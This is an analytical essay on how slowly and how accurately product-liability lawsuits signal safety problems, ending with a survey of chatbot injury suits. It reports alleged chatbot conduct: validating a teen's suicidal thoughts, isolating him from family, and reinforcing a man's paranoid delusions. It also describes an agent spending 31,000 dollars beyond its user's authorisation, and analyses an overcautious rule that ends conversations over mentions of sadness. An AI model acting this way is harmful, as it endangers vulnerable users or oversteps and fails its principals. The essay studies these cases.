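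Free release also lets outside researchers study the model and defenders use it to find security flaws before attackers do, benefits that Ramakrishnan emphasises. But the developer has to find the serious dangers before release, because anything it learns from the first victims can improve only the next model.

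## How long courts take

Decades can pass before a company faces a legal bill for harm its product causes, but the courts often account for only a few of those years. The full process has five stages. First, the product has to injure someone, and if the injury is a disease, the timing depends on biology. Second, somebody has to suspect the product, which requires statistics if the injury also has other common causes. Third, the victim has to find a lawyer and file a suit before the legal deadline. Fourth, the court has to reach a judgment or the two sides have to settle. Fifth, the company has to change the product, which it could have done at any earlier point.

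In the five cases below, the time from filing to a judgment or settlement ranged from a little over two years to a little over six. The other stages varied far more, from almost no time to more than thirty years.

### Asbestos and Vioxx

Clarence Borel began installing asbestos insulation in 1936. In 1969 doctors found that he had asbestosis, a scarring of the lungs, and that October he sued the manufacturers. He then developed mesothelioma, a cancer that asbestos causes, and died before the trial. In September 1973 a federal appeals court upheld the verdict in his favour in Borel v. Fibreboard. The courts took just under four years to decide the case, which he had filed 33 years after he began working with asbestos.

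Biology explains only part of those 33 years. In 1930 a British government report by Edward Merewether and Charles Price found asbestosis in about a quarter of the 363 asbestos workers they examined, and in about four-fifths of those who had done the work for at least 20 years. In 1933 Johns-Manville settled eleven employees' asbestosis suits for about $30,000, on condition that their lawyer bring no more such suits. The company put a warning on its insulation in 1964, the same year Irving Selikoff and colleagues published a study of cancer among American insulation workers. The court in Borel's case found that the manufacturers' warnings did not convey how serious the danger was.

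American use of asbestos peaked in 1973 and then fell, partly because of new federal limits on dust in workplaces. But asbestos diseases develop so slowly that mesothelioma still killed about 2,600 Americans in 2015.

Vioxx, a painkiller made by Merck, harmed patients within months or a few years. But many people who take painkillers for arthritis are old enough to have heart attacks anyway, so a doctor couldn't tell whether the drug had caused a particular patient's heart attack, and only a comparison of large groups could show that it was responsible.

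The FDA approved Vioxx in May 1999. In November 2000 Merck's researchers published a trial of about 8,000 patients in which those on Vioxx had roughly four times as many heart attacks as those on naproxen, an older painkiller. Merck argued that naproxen protected the heart. In 2004 Peter Jüni and colleagues pooled the trials and concluded in The Lancet that the evidence against Vioxx had been strong enough by the end of 2000, though Merck disputed this. If they are right, researchers had enough evidence about a year and a half after approval, but the argument over what it meant lasted almost four more years.

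Patients began suing Merck over Vioxx in 2001, and the company added information about heart risks to the label in April 2002. It withdrew the drug in September 2004, after a trial testing whether Vioxx prevented colon polyps showed about twice as many heart attacks and strokes among patients taking it as among those taking a placebo. The first jury verdict came in August 2005. Merck agreed to a $4.85 billion settlement in November 2007, three years after it had stopped selling the drug.

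### GM's ignition switch

Car crashes injure people immediately, but GM still took about a decade to recall cars with a faulty ignition switch. The switch turned so easily that a driver's knee or a heavy key ring could shut off the engine, which also disabled the airbags. GM engineers had seen a Chevrolet Cobalt shut off this way by 2004, and newspapers wrote about the problem in 2005. That July, 16-year-old Amber Marie Rose died in a Cobalt whose airbag didn't inflate.

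According to Anton Valukas, a lawyer GM hired in 2014 to investigate, the company had treated the shut-offs as an inconvenience because the people handling them didn't realise the airbags would fail too. In April 2006 an engineer approved a stronger switch for new cars but kept the old part number. GM's investigators later noticed that the airbag failures seemed to stop with newer cars and couldn't work out why.

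A lawsuit revealed that GM had changed the design of the Cobalt's ignition switch. Brooke Melton died in a Cobalt in March 2010, and her parents sued in 2011. Their expert discovered the change by comparing the switch from her car with a newer one. The family's lawyers questioned the switch's engineer about it under oath in April 2013. GM settled that September and began its recall in February 2014. A compensation fund eventually accepted 124 death claims.

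This is the best example here of a company learning about its own product from a lawsuit. GM still took ten months after the engineer's testimony to issue the recall, even though it already had the evidence.

### Instagram and the 2026 settlement

Instagram launched in 2010. An early public warning about its effect on teenagers came in 2017, when Britain's Royal Society for Public Health surveyed nearly 1,500 people aged 14 to 24 about five social media platforms and ranked Instagram worst for their mental health. The survey recorded opinions, so it couldn't show that Instagram had caused any harm. In 2019, Amy Orben and Andrew Przybylski found that digital technology use explained at most 0.4% of the variation in adolescents' wellbeing.

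Better evidence of causation came only in 2022, about 18 years after Facebook's launch. Luca Braghieri, Ro'ee Levy and Alexey Makarin used the different dates on which Facebook reached American colleges between 2004 and 2006 to show that it worsened students' mental health. Their study covered an early version of the site that had little in common with Instagram.

The company, now called Meta, had been doing its own research, and in September 2021 The Wall Street Journal published some of the findings. Company researchers had written on a 2019 slide that Instagram made body image worse for one in three teenage girls. Injury suits began in early 2022, and 33 states sued in October 2023. Meta introduced Teen Accounts, with stricter default settings, in September 2024.

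The trials came in 2026. Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, arrived to testify in Los Angeles on February 11 (photograph in Newsday). New Mexico won the first jury verdict against Meta over child safety, according to *Meta’s $18 billion settlement leaves out the child protections* (Gioino, 2026). The other states' trial began on August 18 and lasted eight days before Meta settled.

Under the agreement, Instagram and Facebook will by default cut off users under 18 after two hours a day and between midnight and 6 a.m. These limits don't apply to direct messages, and only a parent can lift them. Meta must also hide the number of likes from teenagers, strengthen its age checks and accept an independent auditor, according to the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (2026). A user who joined Instagram at 13 in 2017 was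 22 when the judge entered the judgment. PPC Land (2026) reported that the judge entered it on August 26, which gave Meta six months to make the changes.

News reports put Meta's settlement at $17 billion or $18 billion. The higher figure includes a separate deal with Texas, according to ComplexDiscovery. Insurance Journal's *Meta Agrees to Pay Up to $18 Billion Over Social Media Claims* (2026) reports that Meta is guaranteed to pay the states only $12.19 billion over ten years. That is about $1.2 billion a year, or less than 1% of Meta's 2024 revenue.

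Meta (2026) says it will pay the remaining 30% only if YouTube and TikTok adopt similar limits and each pay a matching amount. If they do, the daily limit will fall to one hour per app and last ten years instead of five. The condition is sensible, since a teenager locked out of Instagram can open TikTok, and a company that acts alone loses users without protecting them much. But neither competitor was a party to the case, and the Daily Journal reports that the judge doubted the extra payments would ever fall due.

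The settlement doesn't end the litigation either. JURIST's *Meta agrees to court-enforced limits on teen social media use* (2026) notes that individuals and school districts can still sue. According to Legal Reader, a Kentucky school district had settled its case against social media companies in May on undisclosed terms, and its lawyers said 1,200 other districts had filed cases.

### Benavides v. Tesla

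On April 25, 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S in Key Largo, Florida, with Autopilot on. Autopilot combined cruise control with Autosteer, which kept the car in its lane. McGee was pressing the accelerator, which overrode the system's speed limit, when he dropped his phone and bent down to find it. The car ran through a junction at about 62 miles per hour and hit a parked Chevrolet, which struck two people standing nearby. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, and badly injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

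The car had detected the stop sign, the parked vehicle and a pedestrian but did not sound an alarm or brake, according to the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida's *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (2025). McGee accepted that he was responsible for watching the road, and both sides agreed that an attentive driver could have avoided the crash or made it less severe.

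Tesla already had a warning about this driver, whose car had recorded 23 "strikeouts" for inattention in the three months he had owned it. He often pulled over, shifted into Park and back into Drive, and continued using Autopilot.

Benavides's family sued in April 2021, almost two years after her death and three days before Florida's deadline for such suits. The jury returned its $243 million verdict on August 1, 2025 (Hanson Bridgett, *Tesla's "Nuclear" Verdict*, 2025), and the trial judge refused to overturn it in February 2026 (Insurance Journal, 2026). The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026) lists Tesla's appeal as pending. Florida, Alabama and Georgia want the appeals court to reverse the verdict or at least cut the $200 million in punitive damages to three times the compensatory damages (Electrek, *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla's $243M Autopilot crash verdict*).

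Tesla made at least five major software releases between the crash and the verdict, along with many smaller updates. It released version 10 of its car software five months after the crash, and the first test version of Full Self-Driving, its more advanced system, in October 2020. Versions 11, 12 and 13 of Full Self-Driving followed by the end of 2024, and version 12 replaced much of the hand-written driving code with a neural network. In January 2026, while the judge was still considering whether to overturn the verdict, Tesla stopped including Autosteer in new cars.

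Florida law required the jury to judge the car's design by what engineers knew when Tesla made it. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026) emphasises this rule in support of Tesla. The plaintiffs said the 2019 car should have blocked Autopilot on unsuitable roads, used a camera to check that the driver was watching, and braked automatically for obstacles outside its lane. Those points can still guide designers, and many cars from 2019 are still on the road, but the verdict is little evidence of whether version 13 was safe.

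The main change to Autosteer came from a regulator. In August 2021 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) began investigating eleven incidents in which Teslas using Autosteer encountered stationary emergency vehicles. Tesla agreed to a recall in December 2023 without accepting the agency's analysis, according to Tesla's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23V-838* (2023). The new software made warnings more prominent and suspended Autosteer for drivers who repeatedly failed to pay attention. Such a suspension might have kept McGee from using Autosteer on the day of the crash.

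The update went out 20 months before the verdict. NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2025) shows that the update had reached about 94% of the two million cars by July 2024, which is fast for a recall. But in 2024 NHTSA opened another inquiry into whether the fix was sufficient.

### Which warnings came before a product change

A judgment is usually the last of several pieces of safety feedback a company receives. The table gives the year of each earlier piece, using the Melton case for GM and the Benavides case for Tesla.

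| Product | Press report or published study | Lawsuit | Ruling against the company | Internal evidence made public | Product changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asbestos insulation | 1930 | By 1933 | 1973 (appeal) | Late 1970s | 1964 (warning) |
| Vioxx | 2000 | 2001 | 2005 | 2004 | 2002 (label), 2004 (withdrawal) |
| GM ignition switch | 2005 | 2011 | None before recall | 2014 | 2006 (new cars), 2014 (recall) |
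| Instagram | 2017 | 2022 | 2023 | 2021 | 2024 (Teen Accounts), 2026–27 (settlement terms) |
| Tesla Autosteer | 2016 | 2021 | 2025 | 2025 (trial) | 2021 (camera checks), 2023 (recall) |

Every change in the table came after publicity but without a prior final judgment, unless the agreed judgment against Meta counts. Early rulings may matter more than verdicts. In late 2023, two California judges refused to dismiss the main claims against Meta and other platforms, so the companies knew they would probably have to hand over documents and face juries. Meta introduced Teen Accounts less than a year later.

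The order of events can't prove what caused a change, though. In May 2021, about a month after Benavides's family sued, Tesla began using cameras inside some cars to check whether drivers were watching the road. But on the day the family sued, Consumer Reports published a demonstration in which a Tesla drove with nobody in the driver's seat. Tesla was also dealing with other crashes and lawsuits at the time.

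The early changes were also often small. The 1964 asbestos label left the product as dangerous as before, and GM's stronger switch did nothing for people who owned the older cars. Lawsuits may contribute most by pushing a company from a partial fix to a complete one, as the Meltons' suit did.

### Slow injuries and sudden ones

Suppose a million people start using a product each year, and it eventually injures one in 1,000 of them. If the injury appears within weeks, the company can learn of it in the first year, after about 1,000 injuries. If the injury takes 30 years to appear, 30 million people will have used the product by the time the first victims fall ill. About 30,000 of them will be injured even if the company stops selling it that day.

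If the company changes nothing until a court rules, five years after the first injuries come to light, the delay adds about 5,000 injuries in either case. For the sudden injury, the total rises from 1,000 to 6,000, so a faster court could prevent most of the harm. For the slow injury, it rises from 30,000 to 35,000, and even an instant judgment would come too late for most victims.

A long wait also makes a lawsuit harder to win. Witnesses die, records disappear, and the company may be bankrupt, as many asbestos makers were. For diseases that develop slowly, most states start the filing period only when the victim discovers the illness or should have discovered it. This rule preserves the victim's right to sue but doesn't make the feedback arrive any sooner.

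The cause of a sudden injury can stay hidden too, as it did in GM's case, because a crash caused by a faulty switch looks much like any other crash. Feedback is quickest when the harm is immediate and easy to trace. If an AI agent deletes a company's database, the company will probably complain to the developer the same day and can send a log of what the agent did.

A chatbot that gradually makes a lonely person more isolated is closer to Instagram. The harm builds up over months, many users were already lonely, and separating the product's effect from everything else in their lives takes a careful comparison. The developer may also replace the model several times during those months, making it hard to tell which version was responsible.

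## How well lawsuits pick out unsafe products

Even a fast lawsuit teaches a company little about safety if its product wasn't at fault. People can make claims over a product that was reasonably safe or had nothing to do with their injury. These claims cost careful companies money and, if they are common, give everyone a reason to take lawsuits less seriously. Unsafe products can also injure people who never make a claim, which leaves the makers thinking their products are safe.

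Nobody seems to have measured either error for AI. The best measurements come from medicine, where researchers can read a patient's records and judge for themselves whether a doctor made a mistake.

### Missed and mistaken claims in medicine

*Relation between malpractice claims and adverse events due to negligence* (Localio, Lawthers and Brennan, 1991) matched the records of more than 30,000 patients in New York hospitals in 1984 with malpractice claims from across the state. Reviewers judged that negligence had injured 280 of the patients, only eight of whom made a claim. After weighting the sample, the researchers estimated that about 1.5% of patients injured by negligence made a claim.

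They also estimated that the whole state had 27,179 negligent injuries and 3,570 claims, or 7.6 injuries for every claim. The chance that a negligent injury led to a claim was much lower than one in eight, because most of the claims in the sample came from patients who had not been injured by negligence.

Of the 51 malpractice claims in the sample, reviewers found no medical injury in 26 and evidence of malpractice in only nine, according to The Doctors Company's *Harvard Study Continues to Distort Healthcare Quality Debate*. The Doctors Company insures doctors against such claims, so it has an interest in showing that many are unfounded. Some of the mistaken claims are understandable, because a patient who leaves hospital worse than she arrived can't easily tell whether negligence caused her injury. *The nature of adverse events in hospitalized patients* (1991), from the same project, found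 that treatment had caused disabling injuries in 1,133 patients and that only about a quarter of those injuries involved negligence.

*Claims, Errors, and Compensation Payments in Medical Malpractice Litigation* (Studdert, Mello and colleagues, 2006) found far fewer mistaken claims. Doctors reviewed 1,452 closed claims from five insurers and attributed 63% of the injuries to medical error. They had the insurers' files as well as the medical records, so they could use information that emerged during the dispute. The table shows what happened to the claims that involved an injury.

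| Reviewers' judgment | Paid | Not paid |
|---|---|---|
| Injury caused by error | 653 | 236 |
| Injury without error | 145 | 370 |

About 82% of the paid claims involved an error, compared with 39% of the unpaid ones. A payment is therefore better evidence of an error than a claim is, but it comes later. The average claim closed five years after the injury, and one in three took at least six years.

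The reviewers knew which claims had led to payment, and this may have made the payments look more accurate than they were. Reviewers agreed least about missed or delayed diagnoses. A chatbot that doesn't recognise a user's distress fails in a similar way, so experts may often disagree about whether it did anything wrong.

### Applying the medical results to software

If AI users claim as rarely as those patients did, damages will have little effect on a developer's precautions. The developer in the earlier example could prevent $15 million of expected harm. If only 1.5% of harms led to payment, preventing that harm would save it about $230,000 in damages, even if it had to pay them immediately.

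However, lawsuits may provide better information about faults in software than about errors in medicine. A surgeon's slip usually injures one patient, while a fault in a chatbot can injure many users in the same way. If 1.5% of injured users filed claims, a fault that injured 100 people would have nearly an 80% chance of producing at least one claim, and a fault that injured 1,000 would produce about 15. The company would probably learn of the fault, but it could badly underestimate the number of people injured.

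The New York study would also be hard to repeat for chatbots, because researchers would need the company's logs and would have to find out what happened to users after their conversations. With that information, they could draw a random sample of conversations, ask clinicians which ones had harmed the user, and check how many of those users sued. The logs would in some ways be better evidence than hospital charts, since they record every word of the exchange, while a chart contains only what the staff wrote down.

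### What one lawsuit reveals

A claim can be informative even if most claims are mistaken. In the New York sample, about 1% of all patients had suffered a negligent injury, while nine of the 51 claims (18%) involved one. A patient who made a claim was therefore much more likely than the average patient to have suffered a negligent injury, but probably had not.

The same reasoning applies to products. Suppose that 10% of products are unsafe, and that people sue over 60% of the unsafe products and 20% of the safe ones. Out of 1,000 products, 100 are unsafe, and 60 of those lead to a lawsuit. The other 900 are safe, and 180 of them lead to one. That makes 240 products with lawsuits, of which 60 are unsafe. In the form of Bayes' rule, which gives the probability of a cause once we have seen a possible effect of it,

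P(unsafe | sued) = (0.6 × 0.1) ÷ (0.6 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.9) = 0.25

If 10% of products are unsafe overall, a product that has been the subject of a lawsuit has a 25% chance of being unsafe, and one that hasn't has about a 5% chance. A lawsuit is therefore a good reason to investigate a product, but if a company withdrew every product someone sued over, three-quarters of the products it withdrew would be safe.

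The example assumes that every product has the same number of users. Suppose instead that a safe product leads to an average of one lawsuit a year per 10 million users, because some users suffer misfortunes and blame the product, and that an unsafe product leads to three. If the lawsuits are independent and average m a year, the chance of at least one in a year is 1 − e^(−m).

| Users | Chance of a lawsuit if safe | Chance of a lawsuit if unsafe | Chance that a product with a lawsuit is unsafe |
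|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 10% | 26% | 23% |
| 10 million | 63% | 95% | 14% |
| 1 billion | Almost 100% | Almost 100% | 10% |

If a product has a billion users, the fact that somebody has sued is no evidence that it is unsafe, since even the safe product would lead to about 100 lawsuits a year. The number of lawsuits could still help, because the unsafe product would lead to about 300. But nobody knows how many to expect from a safe chatbot. If safe chatbots led to three lawsuits a year for every 10 million users, 300 would be normal. Press coverage and lawyers' advertising can also raise the number within months, without any change in the product.

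Ranking products by their number of lawsuits can put them in the wrong order because it ignores how many people use each one. For example, twenty lawsuits against a chatbot with a billion users is one for every 50 million users. Two lawsuits against a companion app with a million users is one for every 500,000, a rate a hundred times higher.

### How many users were already at risk

A useful comparison for lawsuits over suicides would start with the number of users already in danger. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimated that about 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of potential suicidal planning or intent. The Australian Psychological Society's *ChatGPT sees one million users in mental distress* put this at about 1.2 million people a week, based on the more than 800 million weekly users ChatGPT had at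 the time.

OpenAI doesn't seem to have updated this percentage since. If it has stayed the same while weekly users have grown to 1.2 billion, it now represents about 1.8 million people. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says 200+ Referrals, Adds Teen Weapons Limits* (2026) reports that OpenAI plans to publish its first Community Safety Report in early 2027, but it isn't clear whether the report will include a new estimate.

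The 0.15% figure is rough. OpenAI accepts some false alarms to catch more real cases, and it warns that small differences in measurement can change the results significantly. The figure also counts people who may be in danger, whether or not ChatGPT has harmed them.

Many users would die by suicide even if ChatGPT had no effect on them. The World Health Organization estimates that more than 720,000 people die by suicide each year, or roughly 9 in 100,000. At that rate, about 108,000 of ChatGPT's 1.2 billion weekly users would die by suicide each year. If ChatGPT raised or lowered that risk by 1%, it would cause or prevent about 1,100 deaths a year. In either case, some bereaved families would find disturbing conversations, and some would sue, but nobody would sue over a death that ChatGPT prevented, for example by persuading a user to call a friend.

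It would also help to know how often ChatGPT responds badly to people in danger. OpenAI estimated that an update reduced by 65% the responses that fell short of its guidelines on suicide and self-harm, but it didn't publish how common such responses were in ordinary use. If 1% of the 1.2 million people received such a response, that would be 12,000 people a week. Most of those responses might do no harm, but we can't learn from lawsuits how many do, and a company may prefer not to investigate if it fears being sued.

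### Proving that a conversation caused a death

A plaintiff suing over a death normally has to show that it would probably not have happened without the defendant's wrongdoing. In Raine v. OpenAI, which concerns the death of 16-year-old Adam Raine, OpenAI disputes that causal link. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025) reports that Raine had told ChatGPT he had experienced recurring suicidal thoughts for several years before he used it, and that OpenAI argues the chatbot directed him to seek help more than 100 times.

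Both points could be true even if ChatGPT contributed to his death. A bad response is probably most likely to hurt people who are already at risk, so a history of suicidal thoughts makes causation harder to prove without making it less likely.

Sophie Rottenberg, who was 29, told ChatGPT about her suicidal thoughts but didn't tell her therapist, her parents or her best friend, according to NPR's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026). Without a chatbot to confide in, she might have told one of them, or nobody. A court can read what ChatGPT wrote in her conversations, but it can't tell from them what she would have done if she hadn't used it.

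Statistics don't solve the problem, because a plaintiff has to show that the product more likely than not caused the harm. Suppose 100 people in a high-risk group would have died anyway, and a chatbot's bad advice raises the number to 150. The chatbot caused a third of the deaths, so if the families have only this statistic, all 150 lose, and the company pays nothing for the 50 deaths it caused. If the advice had raised the number to 250, the chance that it caused any particular death would be 60%. All 250 families could then win, and the company would pay for 100 deaths it didn't cause.

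Juries usually have evidence beyond statistics. A heart attack looked the same whether or not Vioxx had caused it, but a conversation in which a chatbot discourages a teenager from talking to his parents is direct evidence of how the chatbot may have influenced him.

### Separating the model, the app and the user

Even if a plaintiff can prove that an AI system caused the harm, several people and companies may have contributed to what it did. For example, Sebastian Heyneman asked an AI agent to arrange a speaking slot, or at least some meetings, at the World Economic Forum in Davos. While he slept, it agreed to pay 24,000 Swiss francs (about $31,000) for a corporate sponsorship. He couldn't pay, and eventually spent nearly 4,000 euros to attend.

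Yao (2026) uses this case in *Acting with AI* to argue that courts should study the log of the user's instructions and the agent's actions to find where the agent exceeded what the user had authorised. Heyneman had authorised the agent to contact people, but not to spend $31,000. A California law, AB 316, already prevents a company from escaping liability merely by arguing that its AI acted autonomously.

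Yao's approach is sensible for dividing responsibility between the user and the companies, but less helpful for dividing it between the companies themselves, because a log can show that an agent exceeded its instructions without showing why. The app's maker may have told the agent to close deals quickly, or the underlying model may have misinterpreted a reasonable instruction. A court could order both companies to pay, but neither would necessarily learn what to fix.

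Developers have a stronger defence when a user intends to cause harm. A woman has sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT encouraged the mass shooting at Florida State University in April 2025. OpenAI argues that it couldn't have known what the gunman was planning and had no duty to warn, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*.

A developer that runs its own model may have account records and conversations that a court can order it to produce. If a criminal instead runs a downloaded model on his own computer, he can delete the evidence. The victim may never learn which model he used, and someone else may have removed its safeguards before he downloaded it.

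Courts have occasionally let people sue without knowing which company made the product that injured them. In Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories (1980), the plaintiff's mother had taken DES, a drug for preventing miscarriage, but the plaintiff couldn't identify the manufacturer. The California Supreme Court allowed her to recover from several manufacturers in proportion to their shares of the market. This was reasonable for DES because the companies all used the same formula. AI models have very different safeguards, so dividing damages by market share would make careful developers pay at the same rate as careless ones.

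Other harms don't reach court because no single victim loses enough to sue. If a shopping agent makes 10 million users overpay by $5 each, they lose $50 million in total, but few will sue over $5. A class action can combine their claims, but somebody has to notice the overcharge first, and many consumer contracts require customers to bring disputes individually in private arbitration.

### Defences that don't depend on safety

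Negligence law often provides no remedy for purely financial or emotional harm. Ramakrishnan wants courts to allow such claims when an AI model acts much like a person committing a serious wrong. Until they do, a developer can defeat some claims without showing that its product was safe.

A developer can also argue that its chatbot isn't a product. Strict liability for defects generally covers products but not services, and courts have been reluctant to extend it to information. In Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons (1991), two people became critically ill after relying on a book to decide which mushrooms to eat. A federal appeals court ruled that product liability law didn't cover the ideas in the book.

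In Garcia v. Character Technologies (2025), a federal judge in Florida allowed product liability claims over defects in a chatbot app rather than the ideas it expressed. A missing age check is clearly part of the app's design. A sentence encouraging self-harm is harder to classify, because it expresses an idea but comes from a model the developer trained.

The judge also declined to rule at that early stage that the chatbot's output was speech protected by the First Amendment. If higher courts rule that it is, claims based on a chatbot's output will become much harder to win. Section 230, which Snap relied on at first, is probably a weaker defence for AI developers because a chatbot generates its own answers instead of publishing what users post. A developer might still invoke it when the chatbot repeats someone else's text.

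### Too much care or too little

While these questions remain open, a developer has to guess how much care a court will require. *Incentives to Comply with Uncertain Legal Standards* (Calfee and Craswell, 1985) showed that this uncertainty can lead a company to take too little care or too much.

In the standard model, x is spending on care and p(x)H is the expected harm. Let q(x) be the chance that a court would hold the company liable after an accident. The company then minimises

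x + q(x)p(x)H

More care reduces the company's expected damages in two ways. It makes an accident less likely, but the company gets only part of that benefit because it might have escaped liability anyway, which leads to too little care. More care also makes a court less likely to blame the company if an accident does happen. This saves the company money without reducing the harm, so it can lead to too much care. At the efficient level of care x*, the company will want to spend more if the second effect is larger, that is, if −q′(x*)p(x*)H > 1 − q(x*).

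The developer in the earlier example could spend $10 million on a precaution that reduces expected harm from $25 million to $10 million. Suppose a court would hold it liable half the time without the precaution and 45% of the time with it. The precaution would reduce its expected damages from $12.5 million to $4.5 million. That saves $8 million, less than the precaution costs, so the developer wouldn't buy it. If the precaution reduced the chance of liability to 20%, the saving would be $10.5 million and the developer would buy it.

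Suppose the developer has taken the precaution, but a court would still hold it liable 45% of the time. It is considering making its chatbot end any conversation in which a user mentions feeling sad. This rule would cost $3 million in lost business and prevent only $1 million of expected harm. But if the rule made the developer look so cautious that the chance of liability fell to 10%, expected damages would fall from $4.5 million to $0.9 million. That $3.6 million saving exceeds the $3 million cost, so the developer would adopt the rule even though it costs more than the harm it prevents.

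Raising damages would make this kind of overcaution worse. Calfee and Craswell show that the right damages multiplier can even be less than one, which means a liable company would pay for only part of the harm.

Mistaken verdicts weaken a company's incentive to take enough care, as well as any incentive to take too much. If courts blamed safe products as often as unsafe ones, a company couldn't improve its chances in court by being careful. Payments on medical malpractice claims are more accurate than that. In Studdert and colleagues' sample, 73% of claims that involved an error led to payment, compared with 28% of those that involved an injury but no error.

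### What secret settlements hide

About 94% of the payments in that sample came from settlements rather than trials. Claims without an error were more than twice as likely to reach a verdict as claims with one, probably because insurers settled many of the strong claims and fought the weak ones. Of the injury claims that went to a verdict, 56% involved no error, compared with 37% of all injury claims, so someone who saw only the verdicts would have wrongly concluded that most claims were unjustified.

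Confidential settlements could mislead people about AI in the same way. The complaint usually remains public, but it contains only one side's allegations. The settlement amount would help indicate how strong the case was. A company might pay $50,000 just to avoid a trial, since defending a malpractice claim through trial cost about $71,000 more on average than resolving it out of court. It is much less likely to pay $50 million for that reason. If the amount is secret, outsiders can't tell these cases apart.

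A company that settles still knows what it paid and what its lawyers found, so secrecy mostly keeps this information from its competitors, customers and insurers. If the company settles before the victim files a lawsuit, those groups may not know that there was a claim.

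## Injury lawsuits against chatbot makers, 2024 to 2026

Garcia v. Character Technologies, the first major American lawsuit to blame an AI chatbot for a user's suicide, ended in a confidential settlement. By December 2026, dozens of people and nine states had sued OpenAI over harm they blamed on ChatGPT. These cases are the most direct test so far of whether lawsuits make AI products safer. The test is a fairly easy one, because families know which product their relative used and can often read the conversations.

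### Garcia v. Character Technologies

Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old from Florida, died by suicide in February 2024. He had been talking to a chatbot on Character.AI, an app whose users chat with fictional characters. His mother, Megan Garcia, alleges that the chatbot encouraged him to take his life. She sued in October 2024 for strict liability and negligence, according to JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide*.

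Garcia also sued Google, which made it more likely that a defendant could pay any judgment she won. *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuits over teen suicides* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the founders of Character Technologies, which makes the app, worked at Google until 2021 and left after it refused to release a chatbot they had developed. In August 2024, Google rehired both founders and licensed some of the start-up's technology in a $2.7 billion deal.

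In May 2025, seven months after Garcia sued, Judge Anne Conway allowed most of her claims to proceed. The Maynards took about six years to reach the same stage in their suit against Snap.

Character Technologies announced new protections for users under 18 in the week of Garcia's suit. In December 2024, days after two Texas families sued, it announced a separate AI model for teenagers. Neither change stopped teenagers from spending hours with an artificial companion. In October 2025, 20 months after Setzer's death, the company said it would ban users under 18 from open-ended chats.

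Nolan reports that the families' lawyers wondered how the company would enforce the ban, and worried about teenagers who would suddenly lose a chatbot they depended on. Some of those teenagers have probably moved to other apps. In a survey published in July 2025 by the nonprofit Common Sense Media, 72% of American teenagers had tried an AI companion.

In January 2026, Character Technologies and Google agreed in principle to settle with Garcia and with families in Colorado, New York and Texas. They did not disclose the terms or admit liability. The agreement came less than 15 months after Garcia sued, sooner than in any of the five older cases described earlier. But the payment can't have prompted the ban, which the company had announced more than two months before. The settlement also meant that no trial would examine why Google had refused to release the founders' chatbot in 2021. Other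 developers might have learned more from Google's reasons than from the size of the payment.

### Raine v. OpenAI

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California, began using ChatGPT for schoolwork in September 2024 and died by suicide on April 11, 2025. His parents sued OpenAI and Sam Altman on August 26. Their complaint, Edelson PC's *Raine v. OpenAI* (2025), alleges that GPT-4o, the model he used, validated his suicidal thoughts and drew him away from his family. The parents want damages and a court order requiring safeguards for minors and other vulnerable users.

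The Raines also allege that OpenAI's monitoring system flagged more than 200 of Adam's mentions of suicide, but that the company never stopped the conversations, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025). If the allegation is right, the system had detected the danger, perhaps without any employee knowing. The lawsuit gave people at the company a strong reason to look at the data they already had about Adam.

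On the day the Raines sued, OpenAI publicly described how it hoped to improve its safeguards, such as by making it easier for users to reach emergency services. It had planned to publish this after its next major update, but OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* (2025) gives "recent heartbreaking cases" of people using ChatGPT in a crisis as the reason for publishing earlier. OpenAI therefore attributed the change of schedule to the tragedies, not to the lawsuit.

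A week later, OpenAI's *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (2025) promised parental controls within a month and said the work was already under way. Some evidence supports that claim. Three weeks before the lawsuit, OpenAI had admitted that GPT-4o sometimes failed to recognise signs of delusion or emotional dependency, and had started reminding users to take breaks during long sessions.

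In court, OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused Adam's death and argues that ChatGPT is a service, not a product.

### Thirty-three cases and no trial date

California allows one judge to handle similar lawsuits from different counties. In November 2025, seven other plaintiffs asked the courts to combine their cases with the Raines'. Four were suing over the death of a relative, and the other three said ChatGPT had harmed them.

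Judge Stephen Murphy granted the request on February 3, 2026. OpenAI had supported it and the Raines had opposed it, according to the San Francisco Superior Court's *Order Re* (2026). By then four more people had sued, bringing the total to 12 cases. The order paused all 12 until a new judge took over and barred the parties from filing discovery motions in the meantime. This delayed the Raines' case too, although they had sued months before the others.

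The new judge, Ethan Schulman, approved the plaintiffs' team of lead lawyers in August 2026, according to MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026). That was six months after Murphy's order and almost a year after the Raines sued. By December 1, the group had grown to 33 cases and the two sides were still arguing about whether ChatGPT is a product, according to The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). No trial date appears to have been set.

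Combining the cases may still produce better feedback in the end. OpenAI's engineers will have to testify once instead of 33 times, and lawyers who can compare 33 sets of conversations are more likely to notice a recurring fault than lawyers who have only one. But everyone will wait longer for the first result.

A federal court may rule sooner. In August 2025, Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his mother and then himself in Connecticut, after talking with GPT-4o for hundreds of hours. His estate alleges that the chatbot reinforced his belief that his family and friends were trying to kill him. OpenAI asked Judge Richard Seeborg to dismiss or pause the estate's suit because of the California cases, but he refused in April 2026, according to the Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026). He reasoned that a company's duty to warn depends on which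 risks it knew about, and that OpenAI may have known different things about the danger to users and the danger to other people.

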